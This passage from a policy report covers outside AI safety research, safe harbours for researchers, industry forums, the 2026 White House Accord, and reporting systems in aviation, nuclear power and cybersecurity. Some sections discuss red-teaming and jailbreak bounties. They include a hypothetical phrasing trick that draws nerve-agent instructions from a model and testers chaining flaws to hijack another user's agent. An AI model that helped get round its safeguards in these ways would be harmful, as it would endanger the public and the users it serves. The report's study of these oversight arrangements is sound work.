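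In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Good-faith security researchers have an exemption, but it expires unless the Copyright Office renews it, and four petitions for renewal were pending in September 2026. Like the Justice Department's policy, the exemption is for security research and doesn't clearly protect someone who studies bias.

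### What became of the safe harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, companies could let trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualified, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

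Researchers need companies to promise both not to sue them and not to close their accounts. A company that made only one of these promises could still stop the research by closing an account, or sue once the researcher published.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposed safe harbour. Leading companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but the proposal's review of seven major developers' policies found that none gave researchers comprehensive protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* repeated that finding in February 2025 and called a safe harbour a top priority for policymakers.

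Researchers also lacked an agreed way to report flaws. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that software testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but that he reported AI flaws by writing a paper and posting it online. A flaw in a model can affect every company that has built a product on that model, so telling the model's developer may not be enough.

In 2025, Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, supported a standard report for AI flaws that would identify the system, describe the problem and explain how to reproduce it. It also wanted developers to state clearly what outsiders may test and to protect those who stay within the limits. The flaw-reporting bill now before Congress would create an official place to send such reports, but that alone wouldn't protect the people who send them.

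The closest thing to the original proposal comes from another bug bounty company. In January, HackerOne (2026) published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of standard terms that organisations can use to authorise and protect researchers. CyberScoop reported that it covers AI safety research as well as security research, so it would help the researcher in the example above. But it protects researchers only from companies that adopt it, and HackerOne, like Bugcrowd, profits when more companies invite hackers to test their systems.

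### AI safety laws protect employees and invited evaluators

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested, recommended clear protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for third-party evaluators. California's SB 53, signed three months later, protects whistleblowers inside AI companies but has no safe harbour for outside researchers. The frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois don't have one either.

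The other protections in laws, draft laws and voluntary codes also favour people who are invited to test. The Illinois right to documents covers only auditors a developer has hired, and the draft Great American AI Act would shield only licensed evaluators. The closest thing to an official safe harbour is in Europe, where companies that sign the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure procedure.

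These laws could even make uninvited research harder. A developer that has to report on catastrophic misuse has a reason to block suspicious requests more aggressively, and its filters can't easily distinguish researchers from criminals. There is no recorded case of a law having this effect.

### Company bounties and official contests

Companies now pay people to find some of the flaws that they once only prohibited them from looking for. OpenAI has a bounty for security flaws, and in March 2026 it added a Safety Bug Bounty that pays up to $25,000, according to GReverse's *OpenAI Puts $25K Bounty on Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Anthropic has a programme for people who find ways around its models' safeguards.

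| Way of testing | Who may take part | What counts as a flaw | Pay | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounties | Researchers who follow the rules | Security flaws and, since 2026, some safety flaws | Up to $25,000 under the safety programme | OpenAI, through its programme rules |
| AI Village's 2024 bounty | Hackers at DEF CON | A reason to correct the model's public documentation | Cash, decided by a panel from the developer | The developer, but a successful finding leads to a public correction |
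| Gray Swan's contests with the UK institute | Red-teamers from anywhere | Making a model break a rule in a set scenario | A share of $171,800 or $40,000 | The organisers and their partners |
| Uninvited testing | Anyone with an account | Whatever the tester thinks is harmful | Nothing | The tester, who bears the legal risk |

Testers tend to be less independent the more they are paid. Both the companies and the contest organisers decide in advance what counts as a flaw, so nobody earns a prize for finding an unanticipated harm. AI Village's approach is more flexible because testers can earn money by showing that a model's documentation fails to warn users about something. It works better for developers that publish a lot about their models, as the Allen Institute does.

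The UK institute has used its experience as a contest judge to advise companies on their own programmes. With the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, it published principles for bounty programmes that pay people to find ways round a model's safeguards. Professional Security says the principles drew on the 2025 challenge. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the two agencies recommend a clear scope, an internal review before launch, and reports that staff can easily track and reproduce. They warned that sorting reports could be expensive and that having a bounty doesn't make a model safe. They left open how public such programmes should be.

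That advice is useful to companies, and indirectly to the hackers who deal with them. But the agencies could also have asked companies to protect researchers who report flaws outside the bounty's scope, since these researchers have the least protection and sometimes the most surprising findings.

### Has access moved from open communities to vetted partners?

Government testers now get much deeper access than a contest offers. AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the UK institute and the US centre worked with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 to find weaknesses in their systems. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers at first thought some of the flaws were harmless. The testers then showed that the flaws, combined with another known weakness, let them take over another user's agent about half the time. Outsiders with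 a few attempts in a simulated setting would have struggled to prove that.

Open communities kept their access to models, at least in 2025. The first Gray Swan contest let almost 2,000 people attack models, including some not yet released, which was more access than most professional evaluators had at the time. The companies hid the models' names so that participants could test them without learning which company was about to release what. The UK institute helped pay for that access, so in this case an official body widened it.

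Vetted partners had an advantage over independent red-teamers in testing the most capable hacking models. The UK institute got to test Mythos, but the public did not. By late June, according to *Policy Pulse*, the US government was restricting access to two models with strong cyber abilities, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No contest could make up for this difference in access, because independent red-teamers can't test a model they can't use.

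Vetting testers in such cases has good reasons behind it. Someone who gets past the safeguards of a model that can break into computer networks has a working weapon, whatever they first intended. A government can check a tester's background and require secure equipment, but doing so for thousands of strangers is impractical. Contests can reduce the danger by using simulated tools, but participants can still copy down harmful answers.

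Vetting also has a drawback, because it narrows the range of testers. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own testers are often too alike and rely on the developer's idea of what is harmful. A government list could have the same faults, especially if it consisted mainly of security specialists.

The case for vetting is much weaker when testers are looking for bias, false information or bad advice. This work requires no secret knowledge, and publishing the results rarely helps criminals. The work needs speakers of many languages who know how a model affects their own communities, and open events like the one at DEF CON are good at finding them. Yet existing legal protections cover this research least, because prosecutors and legislators wrote their exemptions for security research.

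## What became of the voluntary industry forums?

Governments have made more use of the AI industry's promises than of the forums where companies discuss them. California and the EU gave legal force to one company practice, the published safety framework. The White House Accord of September 2026 instead leaves companies to police themselves. Its signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, although four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 largely for that purpose.

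### The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and promised half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry. It grew to about a hundred members, including universities, charities and news organisations. Companies and charitable foundations fund its work. It helped start the AI Incident Database, and in 2023 it published guidance on AI-generated media and on releasing large models safely. The advice on releases depends on how capable a model is and how openly the developer shares it.

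The Partnership can't make its members follow that guidance. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020. It had found no evidence that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes, and it thought civil society's role there was shrinking. The first government AI safety institute opened three years later, so the institutes did not cause the resignation.

The Frontier Model Forum's founders limited membership to companies that develop frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined the original four (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) in May 2024. The members fund the Forum. It also helped create a research fund of more than $10 million with money from philanthropists. Most of the Forum's publications explain how members carry out their safety practices. One series of reports covers how they set limits for extreme risks, test models against those limits, reduce the risks and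 use outside assessors.

The Forum also helps its members warn one another. In March 2025 it announced that all of them had agreed to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, attempts to misuse models, and new abilities that cause concern. For example, if a company discovered that wording a request a certain way got its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it could alert the other members, who could then test their own models before criminals found the same trick.

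Seven companies had made a similar promise to the Biden administration in July 2023. *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* lists sharing information about safety risks and attempts to get round safeguards among their commitments. Eight more companies made voluntary commitments that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The Forum's agreement covers far fewer companies than those 15. Independent evaluators and the volunteers who run databases aren't members, so they may never hear about a weakness that one member reports to another.

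No official body has taken over this exchange. The federal guidance of October 2026 gives companies a way to report some of the same events to three government agencies. But an agency can't fix a competitor's model, so companies still have a reason to warn one another directly.

### The US centre's consortium

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department announced a consortium of more than 200 organisations to support the US centre. Its members included the leading developers, universities, civil society groups, the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum. Five working groups covered risk management for generative AI, AI-generated content, tests of models' abilities, red-teaming, and safety and security.

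The consortium mainly advised NIST on its guidelines. Its influence is hard to measure because NIST also had its own experts and took public comments. But the consortium built on informal work. It gave small non-profits a formal way to advise the government alongside the largest AI companies, and the non-profits stayed independent.

The consortium's purpose changed under the Trump administration. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and instead asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". Members who studied discrimination no longer had a government body to use their work, as had happened to researchers in Britain a month earlier. The agreement is written evidence that these members were sidelined.

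The consortium outlasted the change of president, but it is unclear whether its working groups still meet. NIST has other ways to consult outsiders, such as its open workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. People can attend a workshop without joining anything, but attending doesn't give them a continuing role in writing the guidelines.

### How the safety framework became law

In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023. The company credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with helping to develop the policy, so the idea came partly from an independent evaluator. Anthropic sorted models by level of danger and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

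Governments soon encouraged others to do the same. *AI Safety Newsletter #25* reported that six leading companies had described their plans for managing risks at the UK government's request. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, the signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks, but faced no legal penalty for missing the date.

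The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is much more specific. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead with a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework. The public may see only a summary. The AI Act's underlying duties also apply to developers that don't sign.

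California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain how they take account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name the Forum, but companies could use the Forum's reports to help them comply.

| Step | What the developer must do or promises to do | If it fails to do so |
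|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Public criticism |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework, and hold back a model if its risks stay too high | Public criticism |
| EU Code, 2025 | Give the regulator a framework, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Investigation, and fines for breaching the AI Act |
| California's SB 53, 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

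California made publishing a framework a legal requirement, but left out the most demanding Seoul commitment, which was to hold back dangerous models. A developer must do that only if its own framework requires it, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The timing fits the worry that companies will do less once a law defines the minimum. But Anthropic said that stopping alone made little sense while its competitors carried on, a reason that would have applied without the law.

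### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), the idea came from Zuckerberg and grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes how Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, while Huang gathered support. Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials had also helped to shape the text. A year before Zuckerberg proposed these safety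 commitments, his company, Meta, had refused to sign the EU's Code.

The text itself says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Each company commits to four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
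2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies had already taken or promised some of the Accord's four steps. METR, for example, was already working inside Anthropic. The Accord's main addition was to get competitors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, to accept the same four steps.

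The Accord set no dates at first. After a meeting with the government's task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to these, as Stan reported:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
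| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

None of these dates is legally binding, and a company that misses one faces no penalty. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding". Its signatories accepted that legislators might later turn the steps into law, but Congress is not obliged to. The auditors also have no deadline, so a company could hire one in December and wait a year for a report.

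Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another the firm that designed its controls, and both could claim to have kept their promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would benefit from a rule favouring accredited firms. But the Accord does lack these definitions, and the laws in Illinois and California both contain rules on auditors' independence.

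### Who will write the minimum standards?

The companies are responsible for the standards due in January. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House saying that the signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards" in place. The statement sets no common level, so one company might monitor everything its AI agents do internally while another checks one conversation in a hundred.

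The Accord's signatories could still agree on a shared standard. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This overlaps with the Frontier Model Forum's work, but the two groups' members are only partly the same. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the Accord and belong to the Forum. Microsoft and Amazon joined the Forum but didn't sign the Accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but were not among the Forum's six members after its 2024 expansion.

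The signatories may bring the Forum's reports to their meetings, which would let the Accord build on the Forum's work and extend it to two more companies. They will duplicate that work if they start from scratch instead. Press accounts of the Accord mention no role for the Forum, the Partnership on AI or the consortium, so it seems to bypass all three for now.

The government can influence the standards but has not said that it will write them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the Accord. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work*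 (Gold, 2026). The task force's 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI end in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' standards are due, so the companies will probably have to choose their standards before they know what the government wants.

### Did governments adopt industry's standards, or did industry set its own terms?

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that governments adopted voluntary standards and strengthened them. In 2023, Anthropic could have abandoned its framework without breaking any law, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers in the state to have one. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the governor signed it, which suggests it was willing to have its own practice made compulsory. The EU went further by letting a regulator read material that companies had withheld from the public.

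The Accord is the best evidence that industry set the terms of its own oversight. Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies' leaders drafted its principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The two alternatives discussed that summer also relied on industry. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes one as a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it regulates. The other resembled the film industry's voluntary ratings. Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national regulator in a call to Trump in August. The Accord that followed is weaker than a FINRA-style body, which could have had staff, rules and the power to punish its members.

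Supporters could argue that a voluntary agreement was the fastest way to get competitors to accept outside audits. Zuckerberg and Amodei, who has argued for slowing AI development, both called the Accord "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Amodei's caution with the reaction of David Sacks, a Trump adviser who treated the job as done. If Congress shares Sacks's view, the Accord may delay stronger rules.

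The Frontier Model Forum's view of outside assessment helps to separate the two readings, because it shows what industry wanted before governments acted on it. The Forum's report on third-party assessments distinguishes three uses for them. An outsider can confirm a developer's own tests by repeating them or checking the reasoning, test the model with different methods, or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks. The Forum accepts that outsiders bring independence and may notice problems that internal teams miss.

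But the report leaves developers in control. It says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes", and that developers may use them when, and in as much depth as, they consider most useful. It also warns that few organisations can do the work well and that there are no technical standards for testing frontier models. Both warnings are accurate, as the small size of the field shows, but they also give companies a reason to delay outside scrutiny.

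The Accord's third commitment is closest to the Forum's first use. It calls for an outside assessment of whether a company's controls work as intended, which an auditor could do without trying new ways to break the model. On outside assessment, the Accord goes further than the Forum by making it a standing commitment, but it does not require the assessor to look more deeply.

Legislators have asked for more than the Forum did. Illinois will require audits, and signatories of the EU's Code can skip outside evaluation only in specified cases. Industry largely set its own terms in the Accord, but not in Illinois or the EU.

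The evidence on civil society is also mixed. Non-profits had half the promised seats at the Partnership on AI and many places in the US consortium, but they had no seats at the Forum and did not sign the Accord. On 9 September 2026, advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish his administration's confidential framework for reviewing AI models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework (2026)*). Groups that had helped to advise a federal testing centre two years earlier might now be unable to read that framework.

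Civil society groups had more influence over legislation. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, was among the sponsors of SB 53. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code after consulting about a thousand participants, although some campaigners complained that AI companies had better access to the drafters. Civil society seems to have lost its place mainly in Washington, through the Trump administration's decisions about the consortium's agreement and the drafting of the Accord. By contrast, the Forum's founders chose to exclude non-profits before the US centre existed.

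## What happened in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity?

American officials had to coordinate government safety work with outside safety work in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity decades before the same problem arose in AI. In four well-documented cases, the outside body survived the government's involvement, but three of the four came to depend on government money. In nuclear power, the public also lost access to some safety information.

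### Aviation: the regulator pays and NASA keeps the reports

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but, according to NASA (2021), there was no system for warning other airlines. That December the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

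The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following May. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would be less likely to trust the programme because the FAA also punishes them for breaking its rules. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over airlines, began running the programme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA still pays for it.

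NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens when a pilot reports a mistake, such as climbing to the wrong altitude after mishearing an instruction. Two analysts with aviation experience read the report within five working days, and one may phone the pilot for details. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, as proof of filing, then removes all other identifying details and destroys the original. It may add an anonymous version to a public database. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but can't order them to act.

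The FAA may still hear about the error from air traffic control. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

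A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) also bars the FAA from using the reports themselves against anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

The system received about 400 reports a month early on and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports, and NASA had issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots might miss in bad weather. After 1.4 million reports, NASA stated that it had never exposed anyone's identity.

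These figures show that people in aviation use the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Flying also became safer because of better aircraft and training, and some pilots may report mainly for the immunity. NASA lacks the staff to study most reports closely. Some years ago the system's director, Linda Connell, told InvestigateWest that funding had been flat since 1997 and that only 20 percent of reports got full processing.

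### Nuclear power: private inspections beside a public regulator

In nuclear power, the official body came first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was already licensing and inspecting American reactors when one at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the NRC's requirements was not enough and urged the industry to set and police its own, higher standards. The power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund.

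INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect each plant. In 1991 they came about every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office. INPO tells a company which objectives to meet but not how to meet them. It can't fine anyone or close a plant, so it relies on pressure from other companies. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes its influence to harsh but private reviews and to the personal involvement of chief executives.

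Power companies care how others run their reactors because one accident can turn the public and politicians against all of them. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes the industry's self-regulation as a communal effort that worked surprisingly well. The companies also share the cost of a disaster, because the Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

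Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this law makes the companies insure one another and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, membership is voluntary in name only, which would help explain how INPO gets results without legal power. Devanney admires INPO and is scathing about the NRC, so the claim needs independent evidence.

INPO keeps its inspection reports secret. Plant staff may speak more openly, and inspectors may criticise more freely, when they don't have to worry about the press. In 1991 the NRC's inspectors had to read the reports but could not keep them or use them as a basis for action against a company.

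INPO also sends its members confidential warnings about faults at other plants, and GAO found that the public learned less as a result. The NRC was publishing about 90 safety notices a year, but over two years it dropped about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff planned a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. They abandoned it when INPO sent its members a report on the same problem. Much of the factual information was public because plants must report events to the NRC, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought other plants might be at risk. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had already warned its members.

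INPO, a voluntary body, also displaced some government inspections, which is crowding out in reverse. In 1982 the NRC cut back its special inspections of how companies managed their plants because INPO was doing similar work. By 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after the Three Mile Island accident and more than 90 percent of the time in the three years before Claims Journal's 2010 article. A plant that rarely has to shut down is probably well run, but running time isn't a direct measure of safety. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025 (NRC, 2026). It is impossible to say how much of this is due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. The two bodies still work side by side, and INPO wrote part of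 the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026.

### Cybersecurity: an emergency team at a university

On 2 November 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere soon worked out how to stop it, but they had no agreed way to tell everyone else, and some sites had disconnected from the network that carried the instructions. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had Carnegie Mellon University set up a permanent team, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).

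CERT/CC was outside government but depended on government money from the start. It ran a hotline for victims, published advisories and passed reports of software flaws to the companies that could fix them. It couldn't force a company to act, but from 2000 its policy was to publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if the company had not fixed it. A company that ignored CERT/CC therefore risked having to explain itself to its customers.

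In September 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security created an official team, US-CERT, in partnership with CERT/CC. US-CERT took charge of helping civilian federal agencies defend their networks and received the incident reports that those agencies were legally required to make. In 2004 CERT/CC's advisories, among its best-known work, became part of US-CERT's alerts. CERT/CC stayed at the university and continued to coordinate the repair of newly discovered flaws, so overall US-CERT built on CERT/CC's work more than it absorbed it.

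CERT/CC counted 6 incidents in 1988 and 137,529 in 2003, then stopped publishing the figure just after US-CERT opened. It said it stopped because automated attacks had become so common that the number no longer meant much. A before-and-after comparison can mislead here, because the timing alone suggests that the official team had taken over the counting.

There is some evidence that CERT/CC made software companies fix flaws faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that companies were about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public. Companies were also slower to fix flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed, though part of that difference may come from the kind of flaws CERT/CC chose to handle.

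In February 2023 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which had taken over US-CERT's work, retired the US-CERT name. CERT/CC, the university team, was still operating.

### The CVE list: one paymaster for the whole world

Before 1999, companies that sold security tools each used their own names for software flaws. If two tools each reported a flaw, a hospital's computer staff could not easily tell whether they had one flaw to fix or two. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list to give each publicly known flaw a single number. The list grew from 321 entries in 1999 to more than 300,000 by October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *CVE*).

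Approved organisations around the world, many of them software companies, assign the numbers. MITRE runs the list under a contract with CISA. A 24-person board advises MITRE, which makes the final decisions. The government therefore built on outside work and left MITRE, a non-profit, in charge, but people worldwide came to rely on a list with a single funder.

The CVE program nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE warned that its contract would expire on 16 April, as Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported. Hours before the deadline, CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it for 11 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*.

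The scare prompted several organisations to prepare alternatives:

- Some of the CVE board's members announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the list. They argued that dependence on one government threatened its neutrality as well as its survival, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).
- Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised numbering system, as The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported.
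- The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, developed its own system for identifying flaws.
- VulnCheck, a security company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them if MITRE stopped.

RSIS's *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025), written in Singapore, argues that it is dangerous for the whole world to depend on one registry. But if several registries each number flaws independently, a hospital's staff will again have to work out which entries describe the same flaw, as they did before CVE began in 1999.

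The money now seems secure. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that, according to its sources, CISA had moved the programme from leftover money to a protected line in its budget. The CVE Foundation's co-founder, Pete Allor, now seems more inclined to work with the existing system than to replace it. But MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a board member who asked repeatedly. Some Europeans remain uneasy about relying on Washington, and there have reportedly been talks about making an EU law refer to ENISA's numbers instead of CVE's.

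The programme's main difficulty in late 2026 is the number of flaws that AI is helping people find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery. By 18 September the programme had published more than 67,000 entries for the year, and one forecast was for 96,000 by the end of December (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). The total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). The programme published roughly 540 entries a day over those two months, compared with about 260 a day earlier in the year.

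More entries are useful only if they are accurate and someone acts on them. In September CISA published a plan to improve the records, without targets or deadlines. That month the board discussed entries that wrongly combine several flaws under one number. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board will draw up a series of penalties for organisations that break the numbering rules, ending with removal from the programme. In August, while discussing a pilot scheme for researchers who use frontier AI, it also considered how to handle duplicate findings and who should get credit for them, according to the CVE Program.

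The US government has meanwhile created Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating the response to flaws found by AI, which could overlap with the CVE list. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts thought the government had oversold the programme but accepted that it could help organisations decide what to fix first. Gold Eagle will build on the list if it uses CVE numbers, but if it creates its own records, security staff may have to reconcile the two.

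### Who holds the data, who can punish and who pays

| | Who holds the data | Who can punish | Who pays | If the state withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA, which publishes anonymous records | The FAA, but it can't use the reports except for accidents and crimes | The FAA | Pilots would lose their immunity and NASA would lose the money |
| INPO | INPO, in confidence | The NRC; INPO has only peer pressure and, reportedly, access to insurance | The power companies | INPO could continue, but without a regulator to back it up |
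| CERT/CC | CERT/CC, until it publishes a flaw | Nobody, though publication embarrasses slow companies | The US government | CERT/CC would need a new main funder |
| CVE | MITRE, in a public list | Nobody punishes a company for a flaw, but the programme can remove organisations that misnumber them | CISA | The list might stop or split into rival lists |

In all four cases, the people who collect the information can't fine or prosecute the people who supply it. The cases differ much more in what outside money could replace. A foundation could pay for CVE or CERT/CC, but no donor could replace the FAA's promise not to punish pilots. INPO has the safest funding because its members pay, but those members benefit from its secrecy. CVE has the most open data, but it came within hours of losing its funding in 2025.

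### Are these cases typical?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The review suggests that the success of ASRS is unusual. The federal railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral host and a promise of confidentiality are evidently not enough for such a system to succeed. The FAA had also involved the aviation industry early in designing ASRS.

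Wei and Heim found few reporting systems that try to combine learning with punishment, because the threat of a fine discourages people from reporting their own mistakes. Instead, regulators usually run compulsory reporting for serious harm, and agencies without enforcement powers usually run voluntary reporting.

Compulsory reporting has also had successes. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent. Some of these laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw a further benefit.

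CVE's single list of flaws is unusual even within cybersecurity. For cyber incidents, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. Dams are a better example of cooperation, because an independent directory of dam failures combines records from federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. Nothing similar exists among the AI incident databases.

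Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting, so their review can't show how often such systems fail to become established. They also focused on harm to people and their rights rather than attacks on computer systems, so their findings are more relevant to ASRS than to CERT/CC or CVE. Because they studied reporting, they offer little evidence on whether inspections like INPO's would work elsewhere.

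### Where AI differs

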